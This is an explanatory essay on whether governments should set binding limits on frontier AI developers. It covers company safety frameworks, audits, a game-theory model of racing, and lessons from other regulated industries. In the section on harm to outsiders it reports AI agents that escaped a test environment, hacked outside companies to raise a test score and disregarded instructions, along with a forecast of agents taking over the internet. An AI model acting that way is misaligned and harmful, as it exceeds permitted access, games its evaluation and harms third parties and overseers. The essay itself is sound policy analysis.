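# Government limits on private AI developers: the case for them and the record from other industries

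## Who decides how far AI developers may go

Public authorities set safety rules for companies that make medicines, airliners or nuclear reactors, and they can fine a company, block its product or shut down its operations. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face far fewer such binding limits, and for the most part they decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to build, sell or use. Some people in the industry want that to change. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The broader proposal is that governments, with input from the public, should decide how far AI developers may go.

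The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Definitions differ on borderline models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, included only models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and conceded that their wording was too loose to write into law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Few developers meet either definition. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known.

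In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observed in June 2026 that models that could hardly produce a working line of code four years earlier now write most of the code at the major AI companies. They also browse the web, operate computers and carry out long series of steps on their own. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 those tasks took a person about one hour. Some of the models' abilities are dangerous if misused. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low.

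### The decisions at stake

A developer has four decisions to make on the way from one model to the next. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic held back on all four:

- Whether to train a stronger model. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
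- Whether to release it. The company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Whether to use it inside the company. Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- Whether to let it help build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on future models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the making of the next.

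No regulator ordered Anthropic's training delay, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that holds back alone therefore loses ground to its competitors.

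Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders never see the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies doubt whether their strongest models can ever be sold safely. A rule that applies only at release would not cover such a model if the company kept it for its own use.

Governments sometimes step in. The German broadcaster DW reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, then lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

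### Tools for limiting a company

Six tools are available, here in rough order from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Who acts | When | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company makes a promise about its own conduct | Before harm | No legal penalty; possible bad publicity |
| Disclosure duty | The company reports to a regulator or the public | Mostly before harm; incident reports come after | A fine for silence or false statements |
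| Liability | Injured people sue and a court decides | After harm | The company pays damages |
| Standards with audits | An expert or public body writes the standard; an outside auditor checks | Before harm, and during use | A critical report or lost certificate; a fine if the law requires compliance |
| Approval or licensing | The company runs tests or meets conditions; a regulator decides | Before harm, with checks afterwards | The regulator blocks the product or withdraws the licence |
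| Public ownership | A public body builds or runs the technology | Before harm | Officials answer to the government, legislature or courts |

The order is only rough, since a disclosure law with active enforcement can constrain a company more than a licensing law that nobody enforces.

The timing of a rule matters as much as its strictness. Rules can apply before a product goes on the market (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*), and drug regulation uses both. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how a company must take a new drug through phased trials before sale, and how the regulator can later change the label, demand more studies or remove the drug from the market. Liability is entirely *ex post*, because a court has nothing to decide until somebody is hurt. The prospect of paying damages still gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand, but a weaker one if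 the damages could exceed everything the company owns or if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model.

Disclosure rules let a regulator see what a company is doing but don't give the regulator the power to stop it. How much the regulator sees depends on where the law sets the reporting threshold. A 2023 US executive order, later rescinded, required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, noted that no model had yet crossed that threshold.

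Audits go further, because an outsider checks whether the company's account is true. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to non-public information and to examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally. They describe four levels of audit, from those that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to those that can rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

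The value of an audit depends largely on the terms of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

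An auditor can attest that a product meets a published standard, and when that finding is official, it is a certification. Approval regulation adds a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can dictate how the company tests because the company needs the results to get permission, and the company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. A drug company also has reason to keep the regulator's goodwill because it will have future products to submit. Fines deter a rich company less than a veto does. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology firms can build fines into their yearly budgets, while a drug company without approval has nothing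 to sell.

Mandatory testing loses most of its force if the government cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a staff shortage at CAISI would not delay any release.

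A licence is official permission to carry on an activity under certain conditions, and the authority can withdraw it. *Certified Safe* combines licensing with product approval. Under its scheme, a company would need authorisation before starting a training run above a set amount of computing. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and a test for each one, and the company could release the model only after it passed every test.

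Public ownership replaces the private developer with the government. The US government kept ownership of nuclear reactors to itself until 1954. Publicly owned programmes still need independent checks, since the officials who run them can have their own reasons to play down the dangers.

### Company promises and safety frameworks

AI policy began at the weak end of this range. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having testers attack the companies' models to find flaws, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what the models can do, and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. The commitments were meant to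 last until regulation covered the same issues. They set no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because most of them did not require companies to publish evidence, secrecy about security can be sensible, and some signatories do little model development of their own. But on average, for nearly half of the indicators, the public could not tell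 whether a company had kept its word.

The leading developers have also written more detailed rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic made if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and laws in California, New York and the European Union had begun to draw on them.

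Each company writes its own safety framework, so the thresholds differ. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that Meta required safeguards only once a model had every capability needed for a given threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Similar models could therefore count as safe at one company and dangerous at another.

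The company also judges whether it has complied. At Google DeepMind an internal council reviews the framework's implementation, and at Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees it. Anthropic has added some outside checks, including a yearly third-party review of its main procedural commitments, but Williams and Freund conclude that the company is in effect "grading its own homework". This leaves the company much room for judgement. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on what it expected from future models, according to a stock market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet that threshold. The two statements are compatible, but nobody outside the company had a say in either. The finding also triggered no fixed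 legal duty. Under the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February, crossing the threshold committed it to pursue safety goals that it said were not "hard commitments".

A company can change its own rules, and Anthropic does so often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

Version 3.0 is also the clearest documented case of a developer loosening a commitment. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they fell short. In February 2026 it dropped that language. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, from its own plans to its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in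 place. Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers could take the lead.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever pause and partly because the new policy requires regular public reports on risk. They still think that dropping the pledge makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Nine months later Anthropic did pause releases and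 delay training, although no pledge required it to. Outsiders had no way to enforce the old pledge and have no assurance that the new restraint will last.

Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, although the company had committed to report such information publicly.

### Why drugs, aviation and nuclear power are the usual comparisons

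People who want stronger rules for AI tend to look to industries where companies already need government permission. Anderljung and colleagues listed air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements like those common in safety-critical fields. *Certified Safe* uses the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft designs as its template, and others have called for an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States.

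In all three industries, a mistake can kill people who had no part in the decision, and customers cannot judge the danger for themselves. Regulators in each industry rely on a different main control. Drug regulators approve products based on trials, aviation authorities certify designs, and nuclear regulators license operators and monitor their sites.

The strength of the comparison depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell set out for approval regulation. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the companies making it, measure the risk with tests, and detect development and testing. Drugs meet these conditions well. A molecule is well defined, researchers know to look for harms such as liver damage, and a company that wants insurers to pay for its drug can hardly sell it in secret. Reactors are also hard to build unnoticed.

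Frontier AI easily meets one condition, since it has only a handful of developers, but it does worse on the others. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could define the product neatly, because so many parties build and adapt an AI system. Nobody can yet list the possible harms or reliably estimate their probabilities. Development is also easier to hide. *Certified Safe* names unauthorised use inside the company as one of the main obstacles to its own scheme. A drug earns nothing until it reaches patients, but a developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends.

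## The case for binding public limits, and the case against

The argument for letting governments decide how far AI developers may go has five premises:

1. Developers' choices can gravely harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Competition punishes a company that is careful alone.
3. Companies are poor judges of their own compliance.
4. Choices this large need public authority to be legitimate.
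5. Governments can do the job well enough.

The argument needs all five. For example, someone might accept that AI companies impose serious risks on everyone else and still expect a government regulator to make matters worse.

### Who asks for what

Many of the requests for limits come from inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. The statement soon had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself also endorsed the idea.

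*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for a slowdown. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace. He wants the government to have the power to block training as well as releases. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

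OpenAI published its own plan in June, and Khan (2026) reviewed each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants Congress to pass a national law that draws on recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and then overrides the states. Under the plan, CAISI would test models before release but could not block them.

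On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles those details, the proposal is for a shared voluntary commitment.

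In September, twenty organisations outside the industry, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for firmer rules. They want mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go beyond federal law.

The best-known opponent is David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued more generally in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should mostly deal with harms as they appear. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle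 position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do, and they emphasise reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

### Premise 1: harm to people who never agreed

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company had agreed to be part of the test.

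Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that nobody was hurt in the break-in and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and readers may discount it heavily, but the break-in itself shows that a developer's internal testing can harm outsiders.

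Thierer's approach fits harms that start small and that courts or later laws can correct. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that society will absorb AI slowly, there should be more time for such corrections. The approach works less well for harms that arrive all at once and can't be reversed, such as the theft of model weights or the release of an engineered virus.

A harder objection is that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, every month of delay will let patients die who could have been saved, and those patients get no more say than the victims of an accident would. Premise 1 shows that developers are gambling with other people's lives and that somebody has to weigh the two kinds of loss, but it doesn't show that more caution is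 always better. One reason for some caution is that a government can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

The problem of when to regulate a technology is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change early on, when it is hard to see why anyone should, but change is slow and expensive by the time the reasons are obvious. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) use the dilemma to argue for early rules that regulators can adapt, and they deny that such rules hold back innovation. Their best example is aviation. The chance of a fatal crash in the United States or Canada was 1 in 25,000 per departure in 1959, and in recent years the US and EU figure has been about 1 in 29 million. They give regulation much of the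 credit. Engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the rules contributed. But aviation does show that an industry can grow enormously under strict safety rules.

### Premise 2: the cost of being careful alone

Suppose that two firms, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers are profits, in any unit.

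| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 9 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 9, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 9 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Rushing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms rush and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no malice or foolishness from either firm. Counting the harm to everybody else, which these payoffs leave out, makes the result worse still.

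Now suppose the law imposes a fine F on any firm that rushes. If the rival is careful, rushing brings 9 − F and care brings 6, so care is better when F is above 3. If the rival rushes, rushing brings 3 − F and care brings 1, so care is better when F is above 2. Any fine above 3 therefore makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms take care, pay no fine, and get 6 each instead of the 3 they would get without the law, so a careful company can sincerely want regulation.

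With a fine between 2 and 3, each firm wants to rush if the other is careful, and to be careful if the other rushes. The likely result is one careful firm that earns 1 and one reckless firm that pays the fine and still comes out ahead.

Regulators do not catch every breach. If they catch a breach with probability p, the expected fine is p × F, and care is dominant only if p × F is above 3. The fine must therefore exceed 3/p:

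- If regulators catch every breach, the fine must exceed 3.
- If they catch half of breaches, it must exceed 6.
- If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 30, more than three times what a firm earns by rushing alone.

The last case is a serious problem for AI because much of the important activity happens inside the company, where breaches are hard to see. A firm may be unable to pay a fine of 30, and a legislature may be unwilling to impose one. If the law caps fines at 5, regulators need to catch more than 60% of breaches to deter firms. Inspectors and embedded evaluators increase the share they catch. If regulators can block sales, they don't need a huge fine, except when a firm is rushing to use a system internally.

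The result also depends on the law reaching both firms. If B operates abroad and pays no fines, rushing is still dominant for B. A faces an expected fine above 3, so it stays careful and earns 1, while B earns 9. Compared with no law at all, A earns 2 less and B earns 6 more. If each reckless developer adds to the risk separately, the public is still safer with one than with two. But if a single reckless developer is enough for a catastrophe, the law does little except put that developer in the lead.

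A's government can sometimes still keep B from rushing. If B wants to sell in A's country and would lose more than 3 by being excluded, a ban on sales by firms that rush has the same effect as a fine. Export controls on advanced chips instead make rushing slower or less profitable. If neither measure is enough, the governments have to agree on common rules. Premise 2 therefore supports an international agreement at least as strongly as it supports a national law.

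Sacks's reply to all this is that the companies need nobody's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported. In the table above the firms are free to be careful, too. They choose not to be because each expects to lose. But the objection has more force than the table suggests, since real companies meet again and again. Suppose that both firms are careful for as long as the other is, and that both rush for ever after the first breach. A firm that keeps to this earns 6 in every round. A firm that breaks it earns 9 once and 3 in every later round. If each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, care pays when

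6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Firms that care at least half as much about the next round as about this one can hold each other to a bargain without any government.

But the bargain works only if each firm can see promptly whether the other has broken it, which is what Amodei's embedded evaluators are for. The firms must also expect the contest to go on. A company that thinks AI will soon be improving itself may believe that one decisive lead would end the contest, and so give little weight to later rounds. Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel", in a post quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

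Recent events do not clearly support either side. Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week training delay does not seem to have upset its investors. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although they had fallen below their issue price the week before, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and Amodei announced several other things the same day.

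Amodei also believes that companies benefit from being careful. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, its rivals take an interest in that practice, and he sees a similar effect with some customers. In the table, a bonus of more than 3 for being careful would make care the dominant strategy without any law. He calls this effect very strong, but he also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation anyway. On this evidence, companies can hold back for weeks. It is unknown whether one would hold back for a year while a rival did not, which is the case where the model predicts the worst outcome.

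### Premise 3: marking their own work

Part of the evidence for this premise is that companies set different thresholds in their frameworks, have internal officers judge compliance, and can rewrite their promises. The case for self-regulation is that developers understand their models better than any official does. They also report some failures. For example, the public learned of the July break-ins from OpenAI.

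Voluntary disclosure has limits, however. The organisations that wrote to the Senate complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A company that decides what counts as an incident, investigates it and writes the public account can play it down at each step.

A possible answer is to bring in outsiders who don't work for the government. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A private evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot fine anyone. Sacks also doubts the evaluators' independence, and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

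A legal duty to hire auditors is less useful if the company still writes the standard. Khan observes that under OpenAI's June plan, a developer would write its own safety framework, write the report on it and decide what to redact. The annual audit would test whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of the report with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about what to withhold.

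Premise 3 supports outside checks backed by legal powers. It doesn't show that the state has to carry out the checks itself, let alone that it should license AI developers.

### Premise 4: who has the right to decide

Companies now build nearly all the leading models. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant systems that Stanford's AI Index counted for 2022. So a few private organisations make decisions that could affect everyone, and political philosophers have long asked when such power is acceptable.

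In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit influentially argued that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in their life at will, even if nobody ever does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. To be free, people must be able to make those with power over them answer to their interests, for instance through laws they can contest. By this standard, Anthropic's decision to hold back its models, however welcome, does not solve the problem, because the public was relying on the good judgement of a few executives who could have decided otherwise.

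Libertarians start from property and consent, and ask why anyone else should have a vote if a company owns its computers, pays its staff and sells to willing customers. But customers can't consent on behalf of people who never bought anything, and even Robert Nozick, the leading libertarian philosopher, did not think property and consent settled the matter of risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he allowed that a community may prohibit activities that are dangerous enough to others, as long as it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage.

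The AI companies mostly accept the premise, at least in print. OpenAI's June plan left decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one company. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Khan warns that officials who simply ratify companies' proposals would not meet that standard, so a government must be able to develop its own policies.

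National governments do not represent everyone at risk. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. An accident with an American AI model could hurt people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who have no vote in the United States. The US Congress therefore has an incomplete claim to decide, but its claim is still much better than a company board's because it answers to some 340 million of the people affected.

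Premise 4 is also neutral about the right policy. A legislature that debated frontier AI and chose not to regulate it would have used its authority as fully as one that passed a strict licensing law. Supporters of regulation who lost such a vote could call the policy mistaken, but not illegitimate on these grounds. They can fairly reply that the US Congress has made no such choice. By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

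There may also be a deadline for setting limits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers whether human-level AI could concentrate the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. If it happened, the public would lose the power to set limits at about the time it most needed them.

### Premise 5: can governments do it?

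#### Capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason for doubt in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule can be worth a great deal to each company in an industry while costing each member of the public only a few dollars, so the companies organise and lobby while the public hardly notices. Politicians need votes and money, and the industry can supply both. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over who may enter the market is among the benefits they most want. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The Patriot Post column uses the same example against Anthropic. Its author, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's Claude model wrote most of the text.

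Sacks applies the theory through fixed costs, which a company pays regardless of its size. If audits and safety reports cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market.

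The obvious remedy is to exempt small companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their rules should target frontier developers. Even Sacks said in October that some ideas in a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to a threshold based on computing power because start-ups would eventually cross it as computing gets cheaper. But VandeHei and Allen point out that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Every start-up that succeeds would also eventually lose the exemption and face the audit and testing requirements, which Khan calls a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier.

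Stigler's example is less damaging than it looks. The board controlled fares and routes, and incumbents value those powers highly because they can use them to keep prices up. Congress began to abolish those powers in 1978, while a different agency continued to regulate safety. A body that can only reject unsafe products has fewer favours to hand out, although a slow or costly test can still keep newcomers away. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguished strong capture, where the industry bends regulation so far that the public would be better off with none, from weak capture, where the industry gets favours but the rules still do more good than harm. Critics of AI regulation usually offer evidence that companies want to influence the rules. To defeat premise 5 on these grounds, they would need to show that strong capture is the likely result.

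#### Expertise

Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. Khan found that there is no accepted way to measure two of the four risks in OpenAI's plan, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it will measure. A body that keeps updating its standards is also constantly open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. As a safeguard, Khan proposes ordinary administrative law, under which the agency publishes a proposed change, takes comments from anyone, and gives reasons for its decision.

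Even defining the terms of a law can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan warns in particular that if Congress overrides state AI laws at once and the federal tests arrive years later, neither will be in force in the meantime.

Governments, however, have things that no company has, such as classified intelligence and deep expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They lack access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and enough skilled staff, but Khan thinks the US government could acquire all three. With so few frontier developers to examine, a public testing body might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. The objection that governments lack expertise is therefore mainly about money and time.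 It is a strong objection to a law that assumes the capacity already exists, but a much weaker one if the law funds that capacity first.

#### The state as a danger

Government may also be too strong, or use its strength badly. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of military contracts. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the designation came after Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging both companies to resist.

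In this dispute the developer defended a limit and the government wanted to remove it, which is roughly the opposite of what Premise 5 assumes. If the same government could also veto Anthropic's next model, it could make approval depend on the company's cooperation with the military, and the public might never find out. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, also vowed to use export controls if AI companies did not cooperate with the government, according to a headline alongside The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

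This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, and better drafting can only partly answer it. But the Pentagon did not need an AI safety law to punish Anthropic. It used powers it already had, as the US government did with its June order on foreign users' access. Leaving AI unregulated therefore gives developers little protection from the state. Officials can still pressure them through contracts and security orders, with few public rules about when they may do so.

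A well-written statute could improve on that by listing the only grounds on which a regulator may block a model, requiring published reasons, letting the company appeal to a court, and keeping the regulator separate from the agencies that buy AI for the military or for surveillance. These rules wouldn't stop a government determined to ignore the law, but they would make abuse slower and more visible and give a company grounds to sue. How much protection they offer depends on the country, and a reader who expects the courts to yield to the government has good reason to reject premise 5.

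### Do companies ask for rules that suit them?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone down suits the company in the lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but thinks nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

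An interested party can still be right, so it makes more sense to look at how each company's proposal would burden it. Anthropic's proposal would require a much longer wait between models than the company now observes and would let the government block its products. The Patriot Post column objected in September that Amodei had said nothing about liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his later argument that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted only a comfortable monopoly would be unlikely to ask for all of this.

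OpenAI's June plan is easier on the company, since it gives CAISI no veto and lets federal law displace state law. It also defines safety narrowly, as protection against catastrophe. Khan calls this defensible, because the worst harms lie there, but convenient, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which account for most AI regulation and most of its continuing costs. OpenAI did support keeping liability for severe harms, but only as a general principle.

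The letter to the Senate offers a rough check, because its signatories have no AI models to sell. They agree with Anthropic on mandatory rules, independent audits and states' freedom to regulate, and they disagree with OpenAI about overriding state law. But Erickson argues in a column that some of Anthropic's investors also fund the movement for AI regulation, and even a fully independent group can be wrong.

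The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983, using the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so quietly because they could sell more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits gave people a reason to read the details of the law, though they did not prove the Baptists wrong about drink. For frontier AI, the details that matter most are where the threshold is set, who pays for the tests, and whether the regulator can say no to a company that helped write the rules.

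## What brings governments to act

Governments have imposed binding rules on dangerous technologies mainly after a disaster, at the industry's request, after campaigners exposed a danger, or as a precaution before anything had gone wrong. People who work in safety often say that regulation is written in blood, which overstates the role of disasters, since most of them lead to no law and governments have sometimes legislated without one.

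### How an accident becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. Before a government acts, officials must see something as a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal, and the politics must be favourable, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood. Most of the time at least one is missing. When all three are present, what Kingdon called a policy window opens, usually briefly. Drafting a law and winning over the necessary committees can take years, so advocates who begin only after an accident will probably miss their chance.

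In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied accidents as "focusing events", which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He found that these events help groups that already want change, because their opponents can no longer keep the subject off the agenda. Where no organised group is pressing for a new policy, even a terrible event may change little.

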